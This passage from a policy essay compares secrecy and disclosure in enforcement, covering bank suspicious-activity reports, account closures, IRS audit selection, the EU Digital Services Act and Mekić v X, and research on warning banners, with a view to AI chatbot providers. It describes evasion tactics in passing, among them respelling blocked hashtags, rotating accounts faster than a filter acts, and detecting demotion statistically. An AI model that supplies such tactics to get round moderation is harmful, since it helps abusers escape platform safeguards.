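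Those figures are based on investigations rather than on all SARs filed, so they can't show what share of SARs is useful. A table covering five types of FBI investigation gives a better indication. It shows about 20,000 SARs on the FBI's subjects in 2025, or roughly one for every 240 that firms filed that year. The share that is useful is probably higher, because other agencies also use SARs and a report may become useful years later. Even so, most SARs may never contribute to an investigation that could be harmed by warning the customer.

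A bank can't tell in advance which reports those are. If it told customers about the reports that seemed unimportant, its silence would alert the others. That is a good reason to apply the ban to every report, but such a broad ban is hard on innocent people. Staff at 464 US agencies can search the database, so if the restaurant owner's bank reported her, many officials could read an accusation that she has had no chance to answer.

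None of these figures measures the effect of secrecy itself. To estimate it, researchers would need to compare similar cases in which suspects did and did not learn of a report. That is very hard to arrange because telling the suspects would be a crime.

### Closing accounts without a reason

Customers notice a closed account much more readily than a report about them. UK firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024–25, compared with 45,091 in 2016–17, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The FCA does not routinely count all the bank accounts that firms close, and its figures don't show how many of these customers were innocent or how many received an explanation.

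UK law did not previously require a bank to explain why it was ending a customer's contract. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) reports evidence that customers were unlikely to understand why a firm had ended their contract. Under *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, which took effect on 28 April 2026, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice and an explanation that is "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the bank and about any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

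The rules cover only open-ended contracts that began on or after that date, so most existing customers remain under the old law, which gives them two months' notice and no right to reasons. The bank owes no notice or explanation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, such as fraud or money laundering, or if it can't complete the identity and other checks that money laundering law requires. If the duty to explain conflicts with another legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, the other duty prevails.

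HM Treasury first proposed that a bank would need a reasonable belief that serious crime was involved. Financial firms objected that this test was stricter than the one in financial crime law, and the government accepted "reasonable grounds to suspect" instead. As a result, many of the customers affected by the 453,230 closures would have no right to an explanation even under a new contract. The reform is most useful to people whose banks close their accounts for commercial reasons.

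Requiring banks to explain most account closures may also let customers infer more from silence. When banks rarely give reasons, a customer can't infer much from a letter without them, but when most customers get an explanation, one who doesn't can guess that the bank suspects a crime. FinCEN described this problem with the three companies' files. A bank can reduce it by giving suspected customers whatever true explanation it safely can, such as that it couldn't verify where a payment came from.

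In the United States, a dispute about politics has pushed regulators towards more openness. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Debanking* describes a customer who gets 30 days to find another bank and is told, when she calls, that the bank can't say anything more. The employee on the phone may not know the reason either. The customer can't tell whether the bank closed her account because of her payments, her business or her opinions.

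In August 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to look for "politicized debanking" and, where warranted, penalise the banks responsible. Rules adopted in April and June 2026 prohibit three federal regulators from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, or over lawful but unpopular businesses. The NewsLink Group (2026) reports that one of these regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints to find cases of political or religious debanking.

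The joint statement of September 2026 responded partly to this campaign and partly to banks that were unsure what they could tell customers about suspected fraud. It did not change the law, since FinCEN had already written in 2010 that the facts behind a SAR were not secret. Some banks had probably told customers less than the law allowed because an employee can go to prison for revealing a SAR but usually risks only a complaint for telling a customer too little.

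US banks still have no general duty under these measures to explain why they closed an account. But the law firm Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* (2026) warns that a bank can no longer cite SAR secrecy as the reason for telling a customer nothing. Wider changes may follow. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) notes that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to "fundamentally reform" banks' duties to fight money laundering.

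### How the IRS selects tax returns

For tax audits, US law instead protects the method of choosing which returns to examine. Under 26 U.S.C. 6103(b)(2), no law can force the government to disclose its selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. The provision mainly allows the government to refuse demands for this information, rather than banning its disclosure. Congress added it in 1981, after two researchers, Susan and Philip Long, had sued for data from the audits that the IRS used to develop its selection formula.

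The IRS tells the public that it uses a computer to score returns for the likelihood of error and selects some returns for audit at random. It also publishes audit rates. But it keeps the scoring formula secret, with good reason, because a cheat who knew the formula could change a number on a return in seconds to lower its score. Honest taxpayers don't need the formula, since they can look up what they can deduct in the tax rules.

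The IRS keeps its selection method secret, but it sends a letter to each taxpayer it audits and gives them a chance to produce receipts. FinCEN forbids banks from telling customers about a report, but it publishes advisories on the patterns of fraud and money laundering that banks should look for. Each agency withholds the information whose disclosure would most harm its work. An audit can still work when the taxpayer knows about it, because the taxpayer has to justify the figures, but a money launderer who learns of a report may move the money abroad.

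The weakness of the tax rule is that the government judges for itself whether disclosure would cause serious harm. An AI company that withholds its thresholds for the same reason also judges the harm for itself, usually with no statutory standard for how serious it must be.

### Does the banking precedent fit AI services?

Most flags and bans on an AI service are more like closing a bank account than filing a suspicious activity report. A provider that closes an account for spam usually sends nothing to the police, so there is no investigation for the user to disrupt. The banking precedent doesn't support withholding the reasons from that user. Even when a US bank has reported a customer, it may explain what it found suspicious before it closes the account.

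The comparison is closer when a provider reports a user to the police. If someone has written about buying a rifle and choosing a target, telling him about the report could prompt him to hide the rifle or act sooner. Unlike a launderer, he can't destroy the most important record, because the provider already holds the conversation. But the police may need to find him and the weapon before he knows they are coming. A ban would also warn him, so the provider may need to agree with the police on when to close the account.

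Legislators decided when banks must file suspicious activity reports (SARs), which agency receives them and what customers may know. AI companies set their own standards for reporting threats of violence, and can send a report to whichever police force seems responsible. Their reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC are more like SARs, because US law requires online services to make them and names the recipient. A company that keeps a report of a threat secret also hides its own mistakes from the user it reported, who is best placed to find them.

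Outside supervision is meant to make up for some of this in banking. Examiners can read SARs and check how a bank decides to file them, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act in the 2025 fiscal year. But it does little to help the restaurant owner, because banks risk far more by missing a criminal than by reporting an innocent customer. A regulator that oversaw AI companies' police referrals would need to look at wrong reports as well as missed ones.

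Secrecy about a referral also doesn't have to be permanent, though it usually is for a SAR. When US investigators tap a phone, a judge normally has to ensure that the target is told within 90 days after the tap ends, but can postpone the notice for good cause. An AI provider could similarly tell a user about a referral once the police confirm that doing so would no longer endanger anyone or harm an investigation. The man who was writing a thriller would then learn that the provider had reported him and could ask the police to correct their records.

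## Social media: reasons for removals and hidden restrictions

Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret from their customers, but EU law normally requires social media companies to tell users that they have been restricted and why. Social media companies have also long restricted people secretly, and researchers have studied how users behave with and without an explanation. Social media therefore offers better evidence than banking about the effects of disclosure.

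### The duty to give reasons, and its exception for spam

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store material that their users provide. A service that restricts someone because it considers their material illegal or against its terms must send them a statement of reasons. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of part of the Act, lists the restrictions that count: limiting the visibility of particular posts, limiting payments, suspending or ending the service, and suspending or closing an account.

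Limits on visibility include "demoting content", or ranking a post lower so that fewer people see it. The duty therefore covers shadow bans, which are restrictions hidden from the account holder. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* contrasts shadow bans with removals and suspensions, which users can see for themselves.

The statement must describe the restriction, how long it lasts, the facts behind it, the law or rule the user allegedly broke, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software detected the material or made the decision. A company could meet the automation requirement with one sentence, such as "Our software detected this post and restricted it without human review," and would not have to reveal the threshold. Article 17 therefore requires companies to notify the individual user and name the rule, but to disclose very little about their methods.

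The duty does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which broadly means spam from bots and fake accounts. A spammer with a thousand accounts could compare the statements of reasons to see which versions of an advert the filter had caught, and would hardly miss the few accounts he lost. EU legislators accepted the argument that notice would help spammers evade detection, and judged that spammers' interest in an explanation did not outweigh that risk.

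They did not accept it for everyone who might try again. A troll with one account and the operators of a non-commercial propaganda campaign must both get reasons. The only other exception of this kind covers restrictions that a court or public authority has ordered.

The spam exception may still cover most of a platform's moderation. In a legal opinion, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) cite figures from X, formerly Twitter, for the Netherlands. From October 2024 to March 2025, X took 4,532,028 actions under its own rules, of which 4,415,694, or 97 per cent, were automated actions against spam and manipulation of the platform. It took only 1,506 actions because something might be illegal.

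X's category is probably broader than the Act's exception. But if all those spam actions qualified and 1 per cent were mistakes, X would have made about 44,000 mistakes in six months in one country without having to explain any of them. The exception's weakness is that when software wrongly labels someone a spammer, that person also loses the right to be told about it.

It is less clear whether Article 17 protects someone banned from a chatbot. The article covers services that host users' material, but the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

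### Mekić v X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, posted on X about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. He quoted a critic's objection that companies would soon scan the chats of hundreds of millions of people to find relatively few criminals, and linked to a news article. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post as possible child exploitation and restricted his whole account.

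Mekić could still read and post as usual, but X stopped suggesting his name when people began to type it, left his posts out of search results, and no longer showed them to people who did not follow him. X did not tell him about these restrictions. Universiteit Leiden (2025), where he was studying, reports that he found out from other users who could not find him.

He wrote to X on 13 October and received an automatic reply saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". On 16 October, X reviewed the post again, decided that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, within five days of imposing it but still without telling him. X's lawyers did not identify the post that had led to the restriction until a letter of 12 January 2024, after he had gone to court.

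Mekić brought two cases and represented himself in both. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) decided the Digital Services Act case on 5 July, under a European procedure for small claims. X argued that Article 17 did not apply because it had restricted an account and not "specific information". The judge replied that hiding an account also hides the posts on it. X also relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, but the judge found those terms unfair to consumers.

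X argued that it had in any case explained itself in three messages. The judge found that none contained everything Article 17 requires, and that X had not proved that one of the three arrived. X's last defence was that the duty was disproportionate because X handles a vast number of posts. The judge answered that the Act holds large platforms to a higher standard of transparency, and that X had offered no evidence that the duty was too heavy.

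Mekić won $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the days X restricted him. X also had to give him a usable point of contact or pay €100 a day. The Court of Amsterdam found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić knew the reasons for the restriction by then and had not claimed any harm from the breach.

An award of that size does little to discourage a company from hiding restrictions, since few people discover them and fewer sue. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes a costlier precedent in Belgium, where Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, won €27,279 from Meta over wrongful and undisclosed limits on his visibility. The court relied on the GDPR's rules about automated decisions.

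Leerssen accepts that giving users reasons could help spammers and cybercriminals get around moderation, but notes that Article 17 contains no general exception for this. He also considers this risk mostly theoretical while large platforms comply so poorly with the duty to give reasons. Their poor compliance is a good reason to enforce the law first, but it doesn't tell us how much evaders would gain if every platform complied.

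### What X had to reveal about its methods

The day before the small claims decision, the same court ruled on Mekić's request for his personal data under the GDPR (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that it had not made an automated decision because people had chosen the software's settings. The judge considered only whether a person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account, and found that nobody had.

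The decision also affected Mekić significantly. He used the account for his work, and a suspected link to child abuse could have had serious consequences if X had reported him to NCMEC. X denied making such a report, and the judge found too little evidence that it had. The Rechtbank Amsterdam accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated a post. However, X should have told Mekić about the restriction when it imposed it, and explained what would happen next, so that he could object.

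X had to explain the decision and hand over any reputation scores and labels, along with the entries about Mekić in Guano, X's internal log of actions taken on accounts. It faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it failed to do so. Mekić had not requested the algorithm that selected his post, and the judge added that he had no right to it.

X released the log with large parts blacked out. Mekić had received only about a tenth of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the district court later upheld the penalty payments. X based its appeal on the risk of evasion as well as on trade secrets. It argued in September 2025 that someone could compare log entries with posts to work out which words its software looks for. Even if Mekić's own log was harmless, a ruling in his favour would let people with worse intentions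 request theirs.

Irion and colleagues, who were not paid for their opinion, wrote it in support of Mekić's request. They replied that the log records only the results of moderation, such as the type of flag and the measure taken. They found it unsurprising that X looks for the word "kinderporno", and argued that reconstructing a modern detector would take many examples and that the detector might change in the meantime. They added that X could ask applicants it had doubts about to prove their identity, which most evaders would rather not do, and could sometimes refuse part of a request from a persistent rule-breaker.

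They also argued that evaders would learn little from the log because they can often see for themselves whether a post has disappeared. This argument is stronger for removals and search bans than for demotion, which is harder to notice. They acknowledged that the risk grows as a person asks for more detail about how a decision was made.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, according to *Vragen van de leden Kathmann (GroenLinks-PvdA) en Dassen (Volt)*, a set of parliamentary questions about the case (Kathmann and Dassen, 2026). According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted log and went through the disputed parts one by one. X could not explain how showing Mekić the labels for content unsuitable for the workplace would help anyone evade its systems. Its spam filter labels were few and partly out of date, and X had not shown that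 revealing them would create a concrete risk.

The judges did let X withhold the exact times of automated actions. These would show how quickly its systems respond, which people who run bots could exploit. For instance, if a filter takes 40 minutes to hide a new account's posts, a spammer who knows this can change accounts every 39 minutes. Mekić needed only the date to check what X had done to him. The judges also let X leave out the names of employees, which Mekić had not wanted to see.

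The ruling shows that a court can separate harmless details about a detector from those that would help people evade it, if the court sees both and the company has to explain the danger of each. But the case took two and a half years, and Mekić was unusually well equipped to fight it. In May 2026, lawyers for two campaign groups and eleven affected organisations, many of them queer venues and publications, sent Meta a formal demand over blocked accounts. As Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?* describes, they asked which rule each organisation had broken and whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Article 17 already required Meta to provide both pieces of information.

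### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

Evidence from Instagram strongly supports the claim that people write around a filter once they know what it catches. In 2012, the company announced that it would act against accounts and images that promoted eating disorders. It stopped showing search results for some hashtags, such as "thinspiration", and put warnings on others. Anyone who searched for a blocked hashtag could tell that it no longer worked.

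In *#thyghgapp*, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in communities that encouraged eating disorders. Members invented new spellings of the restricted tags, such as "thyghgapp" for "thighgap", and these became more elaborate over time. Participation in and support for these communities were 15 to 30 per cent higher where people used the variants. The tags used alongside the variants also contained more references to self-harm and other distressing content.

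Instagram blocked tags by exact spelling, which is about as loose a proxy as a detector can use. Each block also fully revealed the detection method for that word, since users could see which spelling had failed and easily try another. Keeping the list of blocked tags secret would not have helped much, because users would notice when a tag stopped working.

The figures do not show that the restrictions made these communities larger or more extreme, because Chancellor and colleagues had no comparable group that Instagram had left alone. People willing to learn odd spellings were probably among the most committed members to begin with, while those who gave up would have left no posts under the variants. The study also gives little reason to hide the rule against promoting eating disorders. Members adapted to the blocked words, and they could not have learned from the general policy which spelling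 to use.

Lawful users write in code too, often because they do not know what a platform detects. Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about what users call "algospeak" for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. The creators changed words, such as writing "le$bean" for "lesbian", because they expected TikTok's software to restrict their videos unfairly. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the creators, like the applicants in the simulated loan market, were adapting to their best guess of a secret rule. If people discussing grief or sexuality use the same codes as people breaking the rules, the codes become less useful as signs of misuse.

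### Explanations and hidden filters on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Moderators who remove a post can explain why but often do not, and the author may not realise that it has gone. In a survey of 907 people whose posts had been removed, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) found that 37 per cent did not understand the reason. The survey appeared as *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*

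In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert applied statistical models to a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study how explaining a removal relates to what the user posts afterwards. Explanations were associated with lower odds that moderators would remove the user's future posts. Explanations written by bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which suggests that a platform could explain removals cheaply.

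However, moderators choose who receives an explanation. If they explain removals to confused newcomers but not to obvious spammers, the users who receive explanations will behave better later even if the explanations have no effect. A drop in removals is also ambiguous, because a user can have fewer posts removed either by learning to respect a rule or by learning to phrase insults so that the filter misses them. This difference hardly matters for many Reddit rules, because someone who avoids removal by adding a missing label to a title has also complied with the rule. It matters much more for a rule against fraud.

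A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that it helps to publish rules. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), J. Nathan Matias tested announcements in Reddit's large science community. Some discussions, chosen at random, opened with a message setting out the rules. In those discussions, newcomers' compliance rose by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70 per cent on average. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between moderators or topics explain the result. Most of these newcomers presumably did not know the rules before and had no strong wish to break them, so the experiment provides little evidence about determined offenders.

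Moderators who publish their rules may still hide how they enforce them. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver and three colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators about AutoModerator. This program checks posts against conditions that each community's moderators write, often lists of words or patterns, and can remove a post or hold it for a person to review. Moderators kept the conditions private because they expected trolls to use them to write posts that AutoModerator wouldn't catch.

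The moderators deal with trolls regularly, and Instagram's experience with hashtags suggests that they are right about lists of words. But the interviews show only what they believe, and the study did not compare communities that hid their filters with communities that published them. Moderators can also avoid arguments by keeping a filter secret, which gives them a reason for secrecy unrelated to evasion.

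An individual notice can reveal part of a hidden filter, depending on its timing and wording. If AutoModerator removes a comment within a second and names the offending word, the author can replace that word and repost immediately, as often as necessary. If the notice instead cites the rule against personal abuse, an ordinary user still learns what to change, but a troll has to work out which word triggered the filter. A short delay before the notice would also slow the troll's tests, though it would frustrate people who had made an honest mistake.

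### Who notices a hidden restriction

If the platform hid the restriction altogether, the troll couldn't run even that test. Techdirt, a technology blog, argues that Article 17 has in effect outlawed a tool that platforms had used against trolls for years. Someone who knows about a ban can open a new account immediately, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter may have done on ChatGPT. A troll who doesn't know that nobody can see his posts may spend days writing them, which spares other people some abuse even if he eventually finds out.

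How long the delay lasts depends on how easily the spammer can check whether he is restricted. Anyone can test for a search ban like Mekić's by searching for the account from another one. For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2021), Erwan Le Merrer, Benoît Morgan and Gilles Trédan tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles from outside the company for signs of limited visibility. A spammer could automate the same kind of check for his own accounts.

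Demotion is harder to detect, especially for people who post rarely. Suppose a platform cuts the reach of posts containing a certain word by 20 per cent, and that posts otherwise get 1,000 views on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A single post with 800 views would not show that its reach had been cut. Comparing 100 posts that contain the word with 100 similar posts that don't would usually reveal the cut, because averages based on that many posts would rarely differ by 200 views by chance. A spammer with 200 accounts could make this comparison in a day, while someone who posts once a day would need more than six months.

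There is some evidence that hiding a comment also fails to change its author's behaviour. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West (2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Facebook's software scored comments and acted on those above certain thresholds. The researchers compared comments just above a threshold with very similar comments just below it, which the software was less likely to act on.

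Deleting a comment reduced its author's later rule-breaking, and this effect outlasted any drop in how much the person commented. Hiding a comment had only small effects, which could have been due to chance. Comparing the two results doesn't directly test secrecy, because Facebook presumably deletes worse comments than it hides. Hiding can also protect readers without improving the author's behaviour. But a platform that wants people to stop breaking a rule has more evidence for actions those people can see.

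Much of the harm from this uncertainty falls on ordinary users. In *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Gabriel Nicholas (2022) found that nearly one in ten US social media users believed a platform had shadow banned them in the past year. Some were surely mistaken, because people ignore plenty of posts that no platform has restricted. As with the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, users who know that secret restrictions exist cannot tell a restriction from an ordinary disappointing result. Some of Mekić's more than 20,000 followers looked for him and told him that he had disappeared. A person with 30 followers might have kept posting and concluded that nobody was interested.

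The available evidence therefore supports hidden restrictions mainly as a brief obstacle to people who do not check whether others can see their posts. There is little reason to expect the restrictions to hold back organised evaders for long, though nobody has published a good measurement of the delay. Chatbot providers have even less opportunity to use this tactic, because a chatbot user has no audience. A social media company can hide a troll's posts from everyone else while he keeps writing, but a chatbot provider can restrict only its own answers.

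## Warning intruders and searchers that they are watched

Chatbot providers can do little with hidden restrictions, but they could instead warn people about monitoring just as they seem about to break a rule. Researchers have run randomized experiments to test whether such warnings deter people.

### Banners on decoy computers

A honeypot is a computer set up to be attacked so that researchers can record what intruders do. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments with honeypots at an American university. Each computer rejected many passwords before it let an intruder in. It then displayed either a warning banner or nothing, chosen at random.

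The banner stated that unauthorised use was prohibited and could lead to criminal penalties, and that the university recorded all use and might give evidence of crime to the police. It gave general notice of monitoring and disclosed the rules, but it did not tell intruders how the recording worked or which actions would attract attention.

The first experiment covered 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, and the second covered 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. The banner did not make intruders leave immediately, and they returned to computers that displayed it as often as to those that did not. It did shorten their visits, although on repeat visits this effect was weaker on computers with fast connections. A shorter visit may be just as harmful, since an intruder can install a malicious program in seconds.

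Theodore Wilson and colleagues therefore looked at whether intruders typed commands, which they would have to do to steal or damage anything. According to START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015), intruders broke into 660 computers over seven months. A randomly chosen 324 displayed a short banner about continuous surveillance, and the other 336 did not. The computers with the banner averaged 4.48 intrusions, and those without it averaged 4.44.

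The banner seemed to affect some intruders. Among those who stayed for at least 50 seconds, those who saw the banner were 8 per cent less likely to type commands. On computers where nobody had typed commands during the first intrusion, someone typed them during the second in 38 per cent of cases with the banner and 47 per cent without. Where someone had already typed commands, the figures were 67 per cent with the banner and 63 per cent without.

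These comparisons are less reliable than they appear because the researchers grouped intruders by what they did after the banner appeared. If the banner drove away the most cautious intruders within 50 seconds, those who remained would not be comparable with the intruders on the other computers.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime prevention programmes, found no significant effect in Wilson's experiment on whether intruders typed commands or came back. It rates warning banners as ineffective, based on this experiment, Maimon's work and a 2017 study led by Alexander Testa. Testa's study also found no overall effect on what intruders did, but it may not be independent of Maimon's second experiment, since the dates and the number of computers (502) are the same in both.

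About three-quarters of the intruders in Testa's study had administrator access, which gives the most control over a computer. According to *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, a comment on the study, these intruders were more likely to change file permissions if they saw the banner, while the others typed fewer commands if they saw it.

### Did anyone read the banner?

In *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion* (Roberts, 2014), Maimon describes the intruders as "people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer". Alexander Vetterl, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought they were mostly automated scripts. Each honeypot rejected 150 to 200 passwords, which few people would type but software easily could. Some scripts also read only the first part of a computer's reply when checking whether it is worth attacking, so a long banner could make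 them give up without any person having seen the banner.

Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, repeated Maimon's experiment for a year on the same university network, with 410 computers and 3,795 intrusions. He added a group of computers that displayed meaningless Latin of the same length as the warning. If intruders had understood the threat, the warning should have shortened their visits more than the Latin did.

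Neither text had a significant effect. The banner raised the rate at which first intrusions ended by 16 per cent in Vetterl's experiment, a difference small enough to be due to chance, whereas it had more than doubled that rate in Maimon's first experiment. Nobody pressed a key in 95 per cent of Vetterl's intrusions, and the rest came from only 25 internet addresses. In a separate experiment, Vetterl asked anyone who logged in to type a number shown on the screen, and only 99 of 78,493 successful logins passed this test.

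Vetterl's figures make it hard to interpret shorter visits as a sign that people feared the police. But attacks may have become more automated between 2011 and 2018, so the figures don't prove that scripts dominated the earlier experiments. Vetterl's conclusion that banners don't deter intruders is convincing for scripts, but 25 addresses are too few to test the effect on people.

An AI provider would face a similar problem with automated misuse. A program can send thousands of requests through an API without ever displaying the notice on the provider's website, and the person who runs the program may never have seen it.

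### A warning on the way to a decoy website

A series of Australian experiments removed bots from the data, so it provides better evidence about people. For *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) built a men's fitness website with an advert for "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child abuse material. The pornography site was fake, and the 419 visitors who clicked on the advert did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers sent 100 of them straight to the entrance page, showed the others one of four full-screen warnings first, and recorded who tried to enter.

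Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used the same fitness website to advertise free pornography in exchange for uploading a sexual picture of a woman. Some of the 528 people who clicked saw a warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18.

| Advertised site | Warning | People | Share who went on |
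|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography | None | 100 | 73% |
| "Barely legal" pornography | Police may trace internet addresses | 81 | 51% |
| "Barely legal" pornography | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| "Barely legal" pornography | Harm to viewers or to the women shown (two versions) | 139 | Up to 62% |
| Picture swapping | None | 102 | 60% |
| Picture swapping | Sharing may be a crime | 177 | 43% |
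| Picture swapping | The same, with an animation of an arrest | 249 | 38% |

The warning about illegality stopped about a third of the people who would otherwise have gone on to the first site. CrimeSolutions rates these warnings as effective.

The message about police tracing, which mentioned a method, was the closest to a notice of monitoring. It worked about as well as the message about the law, so the experiment provides no evidence that describing the surveillance added anything. Messages about getting help also worked. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) found that about three-quarters of men who saw no warning tried to enter the pornography site, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of those who saw a deterrent or therapeutic message. The deterrent message had the largest effect, but fear of getting caught evidently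 wasn't the only reason people turned back.

Some of the people who turned back may have disliked the interruption. The warning was an extra page to get past, and a few visitors will lose interest at any extra step. None of the three experiments included a group that saw an irrelevant page, which would have served the same purpose as Vetterl's Latin. The researchers also measured only one attempt to enter a site, so they could not tell whether someone who turned back then opened a similar one.

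### Warnings on Pornhub and search engines

Pornhub has used warnings on a much larger scale, but its trial had a weaker design. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms. When users in the UK entered one, they saw a warning that their behaviour was illegal and a chatbot called reThink, which directed them to a helpline. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child abuse images, developed the chatbot with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which runs the helpline.

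According to IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023 and led to 490 visits to the helpline's website. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation reports that users did not search for illegal images again in 82 per cent of the sessions with a warning. The University of Tasmania (2024), which evaluated the trial for IWF, found that such searches declined during the trial. They rose again when the chatbot was switched off for a month.

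Pornhub did not randomly choose some users to go without a warning, so nobody knows how many would have stopped anyway. The warning page replaced the search results, which gave users another reason to stop. If 75 per cent of them would have stopped at a blank page, the warning would explain only 7 of the 82 percentage points. The rise during the month without the chatbot is better evidence, but something else may have changed that month. *reThink Chatbot*, the evaluators' slides, notes that the effect weakened over time.

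The figures may also miss evasion, because a user who switched to a code word not on Aylo's list would look like someone who had stopped. Instagram users got around blocked hashtags in much this way. Everyone who broke into a honeypot with a banner saw the same text, but Pornhub's warning appeared only after a banned search, so it also gave the user individual notice that the search had been caught. The rest of the list stayed secret, but a persistent user could test it one term at a time.

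Google Search has displayed a warning above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. In February 2025, it replaced a message about reporting illegal images with one that put more emphasis on the consequences of looking for them and on sources of help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries where the message changed with five that had no such warning. The change reduced the share of sessions with a further search of this kind by 3.8 percentage points.

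The study was not randomised, and some of its authors work for Google. It compares a new warning with an old one, so it can't show how much either deters people compared with no warning. The classifier also flagged some innocent searches. When Danish police arrested a former politician over abuse images in March 2025, searches for news about the case probably distorted the comparison for about two weeks.

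Warnings had less effect on searches in a test on Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymity network Tor. In the autumn of 2025, Ahmia rotated nine messages and on every tenth day chose among them at random (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026, *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web*). On those random days, users clicked a self-help link roughly a fifth of the time when shown the most effective message, which was about harm to children, compared with 12 per cent for a neutral message.

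The share of searches that used banned terms stayed about the same whichever message Ahmia displayed, including one about the risk of arrest. Ahmia always displayed a warning, so the warnings may still have deterred some people. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that threats to trace users are less credible on Tor, where tracing is very difficult. A chatbot provider's warning would be more believable to someone who had signed up with their own name and payment card, but less so to someone using a stolen account.

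### People who leave and people who carry on

Some Pornhub users left the site after the warning, and the reported figures do not show where they went. Someone who leaves a chatbot after a warning could try a competitor or run a model on their own computer. The original provider would record less misuse, but the public would be safer only if the alternative gave that person less help. A fraudster can probably get a convincing email from many models, while someone looking for help with a biological weapon may lose more by switching to a weaker one.

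The most determined people are also the hardest to study. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a small group of Pornhub users kept searching for illegal images despite the warnings. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* interviewed people who had committed such offences. Most had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one ignored it or closed the page. The interviews are biased towards finding that warnings fail, because anyone whom a warning had stopped before they offended would not have been in the study. The decoy website had the opposite bias, because many of its visitors had probably clicked on an advert out of curiosity.

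Warnings also seem to depend on people noticing them. In *The surprising power of a click requirement*, Epstein and Zankich (2022) randomly assigned 1,500 people to see different warnings, or none, before a survey about their own inappropriate behaviour. A warning commonly used in terms of service had no effect on how much they admitted. Stronger warnings made them admit less, especially if they had to click to continue. A provider that mentions monitoring only in its privacy policy will probably deter few people.

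The people who saw strong warnings in that survey had presumably behaved no better than the others, but they revealed less about it. Prominent warnings on a chatbot could likewise lead people who plan violence to reveal less, since they don't need to mention the plan to carry it out. Such warnings are more promising against requests for help with fraud or hacking, because someone who drops the request loses the chatbot's help.

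## Lawful users who hold back when they know they are watched

Prominent warnings can also deter people who have done nothing wrong. A notice aimed at fraudsters on an AI service could stop a nurse from asking about overdoses. Such chilling effects are hard to measure because they consist of things people did not do.

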